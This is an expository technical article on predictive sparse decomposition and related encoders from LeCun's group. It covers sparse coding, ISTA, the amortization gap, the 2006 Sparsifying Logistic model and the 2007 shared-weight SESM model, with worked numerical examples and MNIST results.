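# Predictive sparse decomposition and encoders trained to predict sparse codes

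## Sparse codes, and why computing them was slow

Predictive sparse decomposition (PSD) is a machine-learning method that trains a fast function to predict the sparse code of an input, which otherwise takes an iterative search to find. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008) introduced it at New York University in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, as a way to extract features from images. PSD is the best known of several models that Yann LeCun's group built there between 2006 and 2010, each of which trains a small network to do what a search did before. Researchers who study the internals of language models now apply the idea in sparse autoencoders, which also produce their codes in a single pass.

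Sparse coding describes an input as a weighted sum of a few elements, called atoms, from a large collection called the dictionary. The dictionary is a matrix whose columns are the atoms, and the sparse code is the list of their coefficients in the sum. For small patches of photographs, the atoms usually look like short edges at various positions and angles. A patch that shows one edge then needs only one or two atoms, and the rest of its code is zero.

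### The objective

Take an input $x$ of $n$ numbers, a dictionary $D$ with $m$ atoms, and a code $z$ of $m$ coefficients. The most common form of sparse coding looks for the code that minimizes

$$E(x,z)=\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, $Dz$. The second term is the L1 norm of the code (the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients) times a constant $\lambda$ that sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The code with the lowest total is the exact code, $z^*$. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call the whole expression an energy, a number that measures how badly an input and a code fit together.

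The search is hard because the dictionary is usually overcomplete. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, define this as having more code elements than the input has effective dimensions. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used a dictionary of 64 atoms for patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which is overcomplete by this definition. Each patch has 81 pixel values, but neighboring pixels are so alike that 47 directions capture 95% of the variation in such patches.

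When a dictionary has more atoms than the input has dimensions, many codes can reconstruct the same input. Suppose the input is two-dimensional and the dictionary's three atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The input (0.6, 0.8) equals the third atom, so the code (0, 0, 1) reconstructs it perfectly. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0), which uses only the first two atoms, also reconstructs it perfectly, as does any weighted average of the two codes. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity term determines which one is chosen.

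The obvious measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, often written as the L0 "norm". Minimizing it exactly means choosing the best subset of atoms, and there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to pick just 10 atoms out of 512. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, note that the problem is NP-hard for general dictionaries, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Greedy methods such as matching pursuit avoid searching every subset by adding one atom at a time. The other approach is to minimize the L1 norm instead. This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also the global one, and it recovers the sparsest solution when that solution is sparse enough. In the three-atom example, the L1 norm of (0, 0, 1) is 1 and that of (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 1.4, so the single-atom solution has the lower penalty.

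### Learning the dictionary

The atoms can be learned instead of designed by hand. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned them from photographs by alternating between two steps. With the atoms fixed, they minimized the objective over the code of each image patch. Then they kept those codes and moved the atoms a small step in the direction that lowered the objective, changing $D$ in proportion to $(x-Dz)z^\top$. This shifts each active atom toward whatever part of the input the reconstruction missed, in proportion to the atom's coefficient.

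Their 192 atoms for patches of 16 by 16 pixels settled after about 4,000 updates, or roughly 400,000 image presentations, and every presentation needed its own search for a code. Most of the resulting atoms were localized, oriented edge detectors, similar to the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. That run used a logarithmic penalty, but they report that the absolute value gave qualitatively similar atoms. Lee, Battle and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, explain why it is natural to alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary. With an L1 penalty, the problem is convex in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both at once. Each step is therefore tractable, but alternating between them isn't guaranteed to find the best dictionary overall.

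The alternation has to control the length of the atoms. Doubling every atom's length and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty, so repeated rescaling could shrink the penalty toward zero without making the code any sparser. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues therefore rescaled each atom to unit length after every update, as did Gregor and LeCun. Olshausen and Field had instead adjusted the lengths so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

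### Shrinkage and ISTA

The solvers rest on a problem small enough to do by hand. Let the input be the single number 2, let the dictionary be one atom of length 1, and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The objective is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2-z)^2+0.5\,|z| .$$

For positive $z$ its slope is $z-2+0.5$, which is zero at $z=1.5$. The objective there is 0.875, compared with 1 for the perfect reconstruction $z=2$. So the best code falls short of the input by exactly $\lambda$. Now change the input to 0.3. For every positive $z$ the slope is positive, and for every negative $z$ it is negative, so the lowest point is $z=0$. The same rule covers both cases:

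$$h_\lambda(v)=\operatorname{sign}(v)\,\max(|v|-\lambda,\,0).$$

This is the shrinkage function, also called soft thresholding. It moves each value toward zero by the threshold and sets values with magnitude below the threshold to zero. The absolute-value penalty produces exact zeros because it pulls a coefficient toward zero with the same strength however small the coefficient gets. A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}z^2$, pulls more weakly as the coefficient shrinks. It would turn the inputs 2 and 0.3 into 1.33 and 0.2, and would never reduce a nonzero input to exactly zero.

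If all the atoms were perpendicular to one another, the problem would split into $m$ separate one-dimensional problems. We could then compute the exact code, $h_\lambda(D^\top x)$, in one pass by comparing the input with every atom and shrinking the results. But the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't all be perpendicular. They overlap, so the right coefficient for one depends on the coefficients of others.

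The iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA) deals with the overlap by repetition. It starts from $z=0$ and applies

$$z\leftarrow h_{\lambda/L}\!\left(z-\tfrac{1}{L}D^\top(Dz-x)\right)$$

until the code stops changing. The inner part takes a step that reduces the reconstruction error, and the shrinkage function then enforces sparsity. The constant $L$ keeps the steps small enough to converge, and has to exceed the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. Gregor and LeCun rearrange the update as $h_{\lambda/L}(W_e x+Sz)$, with $W_e=\tfrac{1}{L}D^\top$ and $S=I-\tfrac{1}{L}D^\top D$. The matrix $S$ holds the overlaps between atoms, and through it an active atom lowers the coefficients of others that would account for the same part of the input, an effect known as explaining away.

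Each step takes on the order of $mn$ multiplications in the original form, or $m^2$ with $S$ computed in advance. If the program skips the zeros in the code, the number falls to about $mk$, where $k$ is the average number of active coefficients. For patches of 100 pixels and 400 atoms, a step takes tens of thousands of multiplications in the original form, or 8,000 if the program skips zeros and about twenty atoms are active. This is little computation for one step, but computing a code takes many steps.

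The three-atom dictionary shows why. For the input (0.6, 0.8), with $\lambda=0.1$ and $L=2.5$, the exact code is (0, 0, 0.9). The first step of ISTA gives (0.20, 0.28, 0.36), with all three atoms active because all three resemble the input. From the fourth step on, the first two coefficients shrink by only about 0.005 per step, because shifting weight from them to the third barely changes the reconstruction and reduces the L1 norm only slightly. The first coefficient reaches zero at step 52 and the second at step 58.

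Better solvers existed by the end of the decade. FISTA adds a momentum term to ISTA, but according to Gregor and LeCun it still needs several dozen iterations to produce an accurate code. Coordinate descent repeatedly updates the one coefficient due for the largest change, and each update takes on the order of $m$ operations. Lee and colleagues introduced feature-sign search, which was the exact solver in the 2008 PSD experiments. It starts from a guess at which coefficients are nonzero and what their signs are, solves the resulting quadratic problem in closed form, and corrects the guess until it reaches the exact code.

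### A search for every patch

Lee and colleagues timed feature-sign search on 100 natural-image inputs of 196 dimensions, with 512 atoms, on a 2 GHz processor of the time. It took 2.16 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took 388. The speedup made a real difference for learning a dictionary, but each code still took about 22 milliseconds.

Object recognition needs many codes per image, because the system slides the dictionary across the image and computes a code at each position, so that a later stage has a record of which features occur where. The system that Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built produced 64 feature maps of 128 by 128 positions for each image, which required 16,384 codes. At 22 milliseconds each, one image would take about six minutes. Their dictionary was much smaller than the one in Lee's timings, so the true figure would have been lower, but still far too slow for real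 time. Video at 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds per frame, or about 2.4 microseconds per code. Gregor and LeCun also rule out real-time use because the solver has to run on every patch. A second stage of sparse coding adds another round of searches.

Processing time was also unpredictable, because an iterative solver runs until it converges, which takes longer for some inputs than others. This is awkward for a system that must answer by a deadline.

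### Encoders and the amortization gap

The remedy was to train an encoder to predict the code, which avoids the search. An encoder is a feedforward function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to a predicted code $f(x)$ in a fixed number of operations. The decoder maps a code back to an input, usually by multiplying the code by the dictionary. The simplest encoders multiply the input by a matrix and then apply a nonlinear function to each coefficient separately. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, 2006) had already paired an encoder with a decoder in this way, though its training method still searched for the minimum-energy code.

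Such a scheme is now generally called amortization. A function is trained once and then replaces a separate search for every input. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the term to research on variational inference, a family of methods for approximating probability distributions, and observes that people working on sparse coding had arrived at the same idea independently under other names. Amortization works because the inputs resemble one another, as patches of photographs do, so their exact codes follow regularities that a function can learn. An encoder trained on photographs can't be expected to do well on radio signals, whereas ISTA would handle both.

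What the encoder gives up is accuracy. For a fixed dictionary, the amortization gap on an input $x$ is

$$\Delta(x)=E\big(x,f(x)\big)-\min_z E(x,z)\;\ge\;0,$$

the energy at the predicted code minus the energy at the exact code. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, write it in this form for sparse autoencoders and average it over a dataset to get a single figure for an encoder. They take the concept from O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. The gap is zero only if the encoder is both flexible enough to represent the exact codes and trained well enough to find them.

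In the three-atom example, an encoder that performs only the first step of ISTA produces the code (0.20, 0.28, 0.36). This code has an energy of 0.128, which is 0.033 higher than the exact code's 0.095. The whole gap comes from poorer reconstruction, because half the squared error is 0.044 for the encoder's code and 0.005 for the exact one. The sparsity term is slightly lower for the encoder's code, 0.084 against 0.090, even though it uses three atoms and the exact code uses one.

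### Four measures of a predicted code

Besides the amortization gap, an encoder can be judged by the distance between its predicted code and the exact one, usually squared and averaged over many inputs. Amos treats the two measures as alternative training losses. An encoder can learn by regression toward known solutions, or by lowering the objective directly, which doesn't require solutions in advance. Gregor and LeCun trained their encoders by regression.

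With an overcomplete dictionary, a code can have low energy and still be far from the exact code. In the three-atom example, the code (0.5, 0.7, 0) has an energy of 0.130, almost the same as the 0.128 of the first ISTA step. Yet its squared distance from the exact code is 1.55, compared with 0.41 for the ISTA step, because it leaves out the only atom in the exact code and uses the other two. This difference matters a lot to anyone interpreting which atoms are active, but someone who only needs a compact description of the input could reasonably ignore it.

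A useful code should also be stable, changing little when the input changes little, but exact codes can fail this test. If two atoms show the same edge at angles a few degrees apart, an edge rotating from one angle to the other can make the exact code move its entire coefficient from one atom to the other, although the image hardly changes. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues measured this on video by counting how often coefficients switched between negative, zero and positive from one frame to the next. PSD's predicted codes switched less often than the exact codes. By this measure, imprecision can help, because a smooth encoder cannot follow the abrupt changes in the exact solution.

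The fourth measure is how well a classifier does with the codes, and this was the one that mattered for object recognition. The exact code has no guaranteed advantage here either, because the sparse coding objective doesn't take into account what the objects in an image are. A closer approximation can even do worse. Gregor and LeCun stopped coordinate descent early on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained a classifier on the unfinished codes. Between one iteration and five, the squared distance to the exact code fell from 370 to 31.7, but the classification error rose from 5.53% to 6.71%. They treat differences below 0.1 percentage points on this dataset as insignificant. The error fell to 2.15% when they ran the same solver to convergence.

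## The 2006 model: an encoder, a decoder and a sparsifying nonlinearity

*Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, a 2006 summer-school talk by Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, presented their model as a combination of two earlier ways of learning overcomplete features. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding has only a decoder, so finding each code requires a search. The product of experts, a 2003 model by Teh, Welling and colleagues, has only an encoder. It computes codes quickly, but training it requires slow random sampling, and it offers no direct way to turn a code back into an image.

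### Two energy terms

The encoder multiplies an image patch $x$ by a matrix $W$, which gives the predicted code $Wx$. A nonlinear function called the Sparsifying Logistic turns a code $z$ into a sparse code $\bar z$ with values between 0 and 1, and the decoder multiplies $\bar z$ by the dictionary $D$. Ranzato and colleagues define the energy as

$$E(x,z)=\tfrac12\|z-Wx\|_2^2+\tfrac12\|x-D\bar z\|_2^2 .$$

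The first term is the code prediction energy and the second is the reconstruction energy. There is no L1 penalty, because the nonlinearity makes the code sparse.

The code $z$ is a free variable, and for each training patch the algorithm searches for the $z$ with the lowest total energy. The first term is smaller when $z$ is close to the encoder's output, and the second is smaller when $z$ reconstructs the patch well, so the minimum is a compromise between them.

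*A Unified Energy-Based Framework for Unsupervised Learning*, a follow-up paper by Ranzato, Boureau and colleagues, puts a weight $\gamma$ on the prediction term. With a very large $\gamma$, the code has to equal the encoder's output, and the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a hidden code. With $\gamma=0$, the encoder has no influence on the code. The 2006 model falls between these two cases, with $\gamma=1$.

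### The Sparsifying Logistic

Call each coefficient of the code a unit. For unit $i$ and the $k$-th training patch, the Sparsifying Logistic computes

$$\bar z_i(k)=\frac{\eta\,e^{\beta z_i(k)}}{\zeta_i(k)},\qquad \zeta_i(k)=\eta\,e^{\beta z_i(k)}+(1-\eta)\,\zeta_i(k-1),$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is positive, and $\zeta_i$ is a running average of the unit's past exponentials. Writing out the recursion and canceling $\eta$ gives

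$$\bar z_i(k)=\frac{e^{\beta z_i(k)}}{e^{\beta z_i(k)}+(1-\eta)\,e^{\beta z_i(k-1)}+(1-\eta)^2e^{\beta z_i(k-2)}+\dots}.$$

The sparsifying nonlinearity is a weighted softmax over successive patches. The usual softmax divides the exponential of one unit's value by the sum of the exponentials for all units. Here the sum is over the same unit's exponentials for the current and earlier patches, with older patches weighted less, so the unit's output depends on how its current value compares with its earlier ones.

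Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by $\eta e^{\beta z_i(k)}$ gives an equivalent form:

$$\bar z_i(k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(z_i(k)-b_i)}},\qquad b_i=\frac1\beta\log\!\Big(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,\zeta_i(k-1)\Big).$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, with a threshold $b_i$ that rises when the unit's recent values have been high and falls when they have been low.

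For photographs, Ranzato and colleagues set $\eta=0.02$ and $\beta=1$. Suppose a unit's value has been 0 for a long time. Its running average is then 1 and its threshold is $\log 49$, or about 3.9. A value of 0 gives an output of 0.02, and a sudden value of 6 gives 0.89. But if the value stays at 6, the output falls, because the unit responds to values that are high relative to its recent ones. The output is 0.48 on the second patch, 0.33 on the third and 0.11 on the tenth, and it eventually returns to 0.02.

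The parameter $\beta$ sets the steepness of the curve, and high values make the outputs nearly binary. The parameter $\eta$ sets how many past patches the comparison covers, roughly $1/\eta$, and a higher $\eta$ makes the unit fire more often. The unit's average output over a long run of patches can't exceed $\eta$. The recursion implies that $1-\bar z_i(k)=(1-\eta)\,\zeta_i(k-1)/\zeta_i(k)$. Multiplying these terms over the run cancels all the running averages except the first and last, so the geometric mean of $1-\bar z_i$ approaches $1-\eta$ as long as the unit's values stay bounded. The arithmetic mean can't be lower than the geometric mean, so the average of $\bar z_i$ is at most $\eta$.

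Each unit is therefore sparse over time, independently of the other units. Ranzato and colleagues preferred this to sparsity across the units of one code because a model can satisfy a penalty on the whole code by always using the same few units and leaving the rest at zero. Earlier methods prevented that by rescaling atoms or coefficients during training. The Sparsifying Logistic needs no such step, because no unit can stay on and there is no penalty that lengthening the atoms could reduce.

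The drawback is that nothing directly limits how many units a single patch switches on. With 200 units and $\eta=0.02$, the outputs for a patch add up to at most 4 on average, but an unusual patch could use many more units. The ceiling also had exceptions because some units had to stay on to represent a patch's average brightness, and the training program capped the running averages to allow this. Subtracting each patch's mean made the cap unnecessary.

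After training, the running averages stay fixed. Each unit is then a logistic function with a constant threshold, and the code for a patch no longer depends on which patches came before it.

### The training loop

For each training patch, the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. Compute the encoder's output $Wx$ and use it as the starting value of $z$.
2. Hold $W$ and $D$ fixed and lower the energy over $z$ by gradient descent, which gives the minimum-energy code $z^*$.
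3. Hold $z^*$ fixed and take one gradient step on $W$ and $D$.

Leaving aside two small penalties on the size of the weights, the last step is

$$W\leftarrow W+\epsilon_W\,(z^*-Wx)\,x^\top,\qquad D\leftarrow D+\epsilon_D\,(x-D\bar z^*)\,\bar z^{*\top}.$$

The encoder learns by regression to predict the code that the search found, and the dictionary update has the same form as Olshausen and Field's. Finding the best $W$ and $D$ is a convex problem when the codes are fixed, but the search over $z$ is not, because the reconstruction depends on $z$ through the S-shaped curve. The summer-school talk lists the lack of a guaranteed optimal solution as a limitation of the method.

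The search could run for up to 100 iterations, but after the first few thousand patches it needed only 4 on average. Ranzato and colleagues credit the warm start from the encoder's prediction. The prediction term must also have helped, since it pulls the minimum toward the search's starting point, so the figure isn't comparable with the several dozen iterations that FISTA needs for an exact code, which no encoder influences.

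### Why backpropagation failed

Ranzato and colleagues report that training the model as an ordinary autoencoder fails, though they give no figures for the failed runs. Such training would make the search unnecessary. The code would be $Wx$, and backpropagation would carry the reconstruction error through the decoder and the nonlinearity to the encoder's weights.

Their explanation is saturation. Backpropagation through the Sparsifying Logistic multiplies the gradient by the slope of the curve, $\beta\,\bar z_i(1-\bar z_i)$. With $\beta=1$, the slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5, about 0.02 at an output of 0.02, and about 0.001 at an output of 0.001. In a sparse code most units are almost fully off most of the time, so almost no gradient reaches the encoder.

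The search over $z$ has to pass through the same curve, so it isn't obvious why it should do better. Setting the derivative of the energy to zero gives

$$z^*-Wx=\beta\,\bar z^*(1-\bar z^*)\odot D^\top(x-D\bar z^*),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The left side is the error that the encoder learns to correct. The right side is the signal backpropagation would send, except that the slope and the reconstruction error are taken at the optimized code instead of at the encoder's output. The search can move a unit off the flat part of the curve before the encoder learns from it.

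Suppose a single unit has a threshold of 3.9 and $\beta=1$, and the patch is identical to its atom, which has a squared length of 30. The encoder predicts 0, so the unit's output is 0.02 when it should be near 1. Backpropagation gives a gradient of 0.58. With a free code, the slope of the nonlinearity grows as $z$ rises, and gradient descent continues until $z=3.84$, where the output is 0.49. The encoder then has an error of 3.84 to correct, almost seven times the gradient from backpropagation. This works only if the prediction starts close enough to the threshold. If the encoder predicts $-3$, the free code moves by only 0.03. The adaptive threshold keeps the unit from being stuck there permanently, because it falls if the unit's values stay low.

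Ranzato and colleagues conjecture a more general reason, which is that the codes give the optimizer many more numbers to adjust than the encoder does. They suspect this makes the problem better conditioned and reduces the danger of local minima. In their experiment with photographs, the codes of all the training patches contained 20 million numbers, and the encoder had 28,800 weights.

Later results suggest that the nonlinearity was the main obstacle. Ranzato's *Unsupervised Learning of Feature Hierarchies* (2009) reports that plain autoencoder training worked in a later model from the group, which used a smoother encoder and an L1 penalty. This training was fast and gave good features when the code was not much larger than the input. For highly overcomplete codes, optimizing the codes separately still gave better features.

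### Filters from photographs and digits

The first experiment used 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs in the Berkeley segmentation dataset. The code had 200 units, about twice the effective dimension of the patches. The only preprocessing was to subtract a global mean and divide by a constant, whereas most competing methods first had to whiten the images, removing the correlations between pixels. Ranzato and colleagues trained the model in under 30 minutes on a 2 GHz processor, or less than 18 milliseconds per patch, including the search and the weight updates. The filters were close to their final form after a few minutes.

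The atoms were localized, oriented edge detectors at various scales, much like those of sparse coding. The encoder's filters (the rows of $W$) were nearly identical to the atoms, apart from a scale factor, although nothing in the energy requires this. The group's next model enforced it by making the encoder and decoder share one set of weights.

If $W$ is a multiple of $D^\top$, the encoder followed by the logistic has the same structure as the first step of ISTA, with the logistic in place of the shrinkage function. It has no counterpart to the matrix $S$, so explaining away happens only during training, in the search for $z$.

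With 196 units and $\eta=0.01$, the model learned straight and curved pieces of pen strokes from the 60,000 training digits of MNIST. It reconstructed one test digit as the sum of nine of these pieces, seven with a coefficient of 1 and two with a coefficient of 0.8. A variant trained on photographs arranged the filters on a grid so that neighboring filters resembled one another.

### The accuracy of the predicted codes

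Once the model is trained, computing a code takes one matrix multiplication and a pass through the logistic functions. Ranzato and colleagues write that this accurately predicts the minimum-energy code, but they don't report how accurate the prediction is, either as the distance between $Wx$ and $z^*$ or as the amortization gap. In this model, the amortization gap is the reconstruction energy at $Wx$ minus the lowest total energy. The search took 4 iterations on average, which is consistent with good predictions but is weak evidence for them, because they don't say how far the code moved or when the search stopped.

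Even a small measured distance would have been hard to interpret, because the prediction term pulls the target $z^*$ toward the encoder's output $Wx$, so the two would be fairly close even if the encoder were mediocre. Dropping that term would make the target independent of the encoder, but the code would no longer have to be sparse. With the thresholds fixed after training, the prediction term is the only part of the energy that discourages a unit from switching on.

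A denoising experiment in the follow-up paper provides some indirect evidence that the predicted codes are useful. Ranzato and colleagues trained the model to reconstruct clean image patches from noisy ones, then used the encoder and decoder to clean test photographs without any search. They compared the model with three specialized methods on five images at three noise levels. A wavelet method by Portilla and colleagues did best in 12 of the 15 cases, and the encoder-decoder model did best in the other three, all with the same image. The model beat Elad and Aharon's method, which searches for a sparse code over a learned dictionary, in 11 of the 15 cases. Fast predicted codes could therefore compete with searched ones on this task, although the two systems also differed in their dictionaries and training.

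### Digit recognition

For classification, Ranzato and colleagues used the learned filters to initialize a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and feeds the results to further layers. They trained the 2006 model on 5 by 5 patches of MNIST digits, with 50 units, and copied the encoder's filters into the network's first layer. That layer stayed fixed for the first 10 passes through the labeled digits, after which training adjusted the whole network. The control was the same network with a random first layer. The error rates on the test set were:

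| Training set | Random first layer | Learned first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 digits | 1.01% | 0.89% |
| 60,000 digits | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| 60,000 digits plus 550,000 distorted copies | 0.49% | 0.39% |

Ranzato and colleagues describe the 0.60% error as the best result they knew of for a method trained on the original digits, without straightening them or adding distorted copies. The 0.39% error was the lowest reported on MNIST at the time, but the earlier record, set by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt in 2003, was 0.40%. The difference is one image in the test set of 10,000, and Ranzato and colleagues note that it is not statistically significant.

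Their caveat covers only the record, but the gains over a random first layer are also small, at 12, 10 and 10 images. If the two networks made their errors independently, each gain would be about one standard error. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both networks classified the same test digits, and all three differences are in the same direction. However, the paper reports only one error rate per condition, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary with the random starting weights. If the gain is real, it comes from better generalization, because the randomly initialized network already had a training error of only 0.01% on the undistorted digits, according to the summer-school talk.

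These results measure how well the filters work as a starting point for supervised training. The network never computes a minimum-energy code, and supervised training then changes the filters, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the encoder predicts codes.

The record lasted until Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) reached 0.35% error with plain backpropagation in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained a fully connected network with 12 million weights on a graphics card, using a constant supply of distorted digits and no unsupervised stage.

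## The 2007 model: encoder and decoder sharing one set of filters

Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun made the match between encoder filters and atoms a requirement in *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks* (2007). Their Sparse Encoding Symmetric Machine (SESM) has a single matrix $D$. The decoder multiplies a code by $D$, and the encoder multiplies an input by the transpose, $D^\top$. The paper also replaces the Sparsifying Logistic with an ordinary logistic function and a sparsity penalty.

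### The loss

For an input $x$ and a code $z$, the loss is

$$\alpha_e\|z-(D^\top x+b)\|_2^2+\|x-(D\,l(z)+c)\|_2^2+\alpha_s\sum_i\log\!\big(1+l(z_i)^2\big)+\alpha_r\|D\|_1 ,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are learned biases and $l(v)=1/(1+e^{-gv})$ is the logistic function with a fixed gain $g$.

The first two terms are the prediction and reconstruction energies of the 2006 model, with shared weights and added biases. Ranzato and colleagues set $\alpha_e$ to 1 and the gain $g$ to 7. With this gain, the logistic rises from 0.03 at $-0.5$ to 0.97 at $0.5$, so most units are nearly off or nearly on. The encoder's bias now sets how well an input has to match an atom to switch the unit on, and this threshold no longer depends on the unit's recent history.

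The third term makes the code sparse. It is zero for a unit that is off and $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for a unit that is fully on, so for nearly binary units it is roughly proportional to the number of active ones. With $\alpha_s=0.2$, the setting used for learning digit filters, each active unit adds 0.14 to the loss, about as much as the squared error from getting one pixel wrong by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. This penalty discourages a single patch from switching on many units, whereas the 2006 model limited only how often each unit fired. The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $D$, which suppresses noise in the filters and keeps them localized.

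Training alternates between a search for the code and one gradient step on the parameters, as in 2006. Because $D$ appears in both the encoder and the decoder, its update has two parts. Leaving out the penalty on the filters, it is

$$D\leftarrow D+\epsilon\Big[(x-D\,l(z^*)-c)\,l(z^*)^\top+\alpha_e\,x\,(z^*-D^\top x-b)^\top\Big].$$

The first part moves the active atoms toward the part of the input missing from the reconstruction. The second moves an atom toward the input if its coefficient from the search is higher than the encoder predicted, and away from the input if it is lower.

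### Why the atoms need no normalization

A penalty on the code brings back the scaling problem of ordinary sparse coding. The usual remedy is to rescale the atoms after every update, but Ranzato and colleagues object that this makes it unclear which objective the training minimizes.

Sharing the filters raises the energy of long atoms. If we ignore the logistic and the biases, an input of length 1 that points in the same direction as an atom of length 2 can be reconstructed perfectly with a coefficient of 0.5. A separate encoder could predict this coefficient, which has half the L1 penalty of the one needed with an atom of length 1. A shared encoder has to predict 2, because its filter is the atom itself, and decoding that prediction gives a reconstruction four times as long as the input. The best compromise the search can find is a code of 0.8, with a combined prediction and reconstruction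 energy of 1.8. With an atom of length 1, that energy would be zero.

The logistic limits each output to at most 1, but the conflict remains, since a longer atom needs a smaller output while a longer filter predicts a larger one. This argument is only intuitive, because a more negative bias could offset the larger prediction for some inputs. The penalty on $D$ also discourages long filters. The paper reports no run without that penalty, so it is unclear how much of the scaling is due to sharing.

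### What a shared encoder cannot learn

A shared encoder compares each atom with the whole input, so it cannot learn explaining away. Ranzato derives the competition between atoms from the sparse coding objective, and for atoms $d_i$ of unit length the exact code satisfies

$$z_i=h_\lambda\Big(d_i^\top\big(x-\sum_{k\neq i}d_k z_k\big)\Big).$$

The exact solution compares atom $i$ only with what the other active atoms leave over.

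A separate encoder can learn some of this competition. In the earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the shared filter for the first atom is (1, 0), which gives a response of 0.6 to the third atom. Doubling the contrast raises that response to 1.2, which is more than the filter's response of 1 to its own atom at normal contrast. No fixed threshold can therefore accept the first atom at normal contrast and reject the third at double contrast. A separate encoder could use the filter (1, −0.75), which gives 1 for the first atom and 0 for the third at any contrast. But a filter for $n$-dimensional inputs can generally cancel only $n-1$ other atoms, so with a large overcomplete dictionary even a separate linear encoder leaves some of the overlap for the search to resolve.

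There is little sign that sharing hurt recognition. Ranzato later trained two sparse autoencoders without a search and tested their features on Caltech 101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The version with shared weights classified 46% of the images correctly, and the version with separate weights 43%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the shared version had a sparsity weight of 0.2 instead of 0.6, and its codes were less sparse.

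### Sparsity in place of the partition function

The usual reason for wanting a sparse code is that it gives a simple description of the input. The group had another reason, which Ranzato and colleagues set out in the 2007 framework paper. They treat a model as a function that assigns an energy to every possible input:

$$F(x)=\min_z\big[\gamma E_{\text{enc}}(x,z)+E_{\text{dec}}(x,z)\big].$$

The two terms are the prediction and reconstruction energies, with the weight $\gamma$ as before. Many older methods are special cases. K-means clustering, which represents an input by the nearest of a fixed number of prototypes, has only a decoder. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions in which the data vary most, forces the code to equal the encoder's output.

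A good model gives low energy to inputs that resemble the training data and higher energy to everything else. Low reconstruction error on the training data achieves only the first half. If the code is at least as large as the input and has no other restriction, the model can copy any input. It then reconstructs random static as well as digits and gives both low energy, which the paper calls a flat energy surface.

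Probabilistic models avoid flat surfaces by turning energies into probabilities that must add up to 1:

$$P(x)=\frac{e^{-\beta F(x)}}{\int e^{-\beta F(y)}\,dy}.$$

The denominator is the partition function, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Maximizing the likelihood of the training data is equivalent to minimizing the average of

$$F(x)+\frac1\beta\log\int e^{-\beta F(y)}\,dy .$$

The first term lowers the energy of the training inputs, and the second raises energy everywhere else, most strongly where the model wrongly assigns a high probability. The integral is hard to compute because it covers every possible input, which for images of 28 by 28 pixels is a space of 784 dimensions.

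A limit on the code can do a similar job without the integral. LeCun, in *Learning a Deep Hierarchy of Sparse and Invariant Features*, gives the simplest case, a code that can only be 0 or 1. The decoder then has only two possible outputs, so only two inputs have zero energy, and the energy rises with the squared distance from them. The same reasoning works for a code with $K$ possible values. The function $e^{-\beta F(y)}$ is then at most the sum of $K$ bell curves, one around each possible reconstruction, and each has an integral of $(\pi/\beta)^{n/2}$. Therefore

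$$\frac1\beta\log\int e^{-\beta F(y)}\,dy\;\le\;\frac1\beta\Big(\log K+\frac n2\log\frac\pi\beta\Big).$$

Only $\log K$ depends on the code, and it measures the most information the code can carry. Reducing that information lowers the upper bound on the partition function. Sparsity reduces it a lot. A code of 200 binary units can carry 200 bits, but only about 54 if at most 10 units can be on.

Ranzato proves a related result for continuous codes. If a code can have at most $d$ nonzero coefficients, the low-energy inputs lie close to the subspaces that $d$ atoms span. Within a bounded region, these inputs fill less volume as $d$ decreases, provided the threshold for low energy is small enough.

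The framework paper illustrates the argument with 10,000 points along a spiral in a plane:

| Model | Where the energy is low |
|---|---|
| PCA, one component | Along a straight line |
| PCA, two components | Everywhere |
| K-means, 20 prototypes | In separate spots along the spiral |
| Autoencoder, 20 hidden units, no limit on the code | Everywhere, or nearly so |
| 2006 model, 20 sparse units | In a groove along the spiral |

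Ranzato and colleagues also trained the 20-unit autoencoder by maximum likelihood, replacing the integral with a sum over about 10,000 grid points. This prevented the flat surface, but training was slow and the reconstructions were poor. They warn against reading too much into a two-dimensional example, since the real difficulties arise in many dimensions.

### How close this is to maximum likelihood

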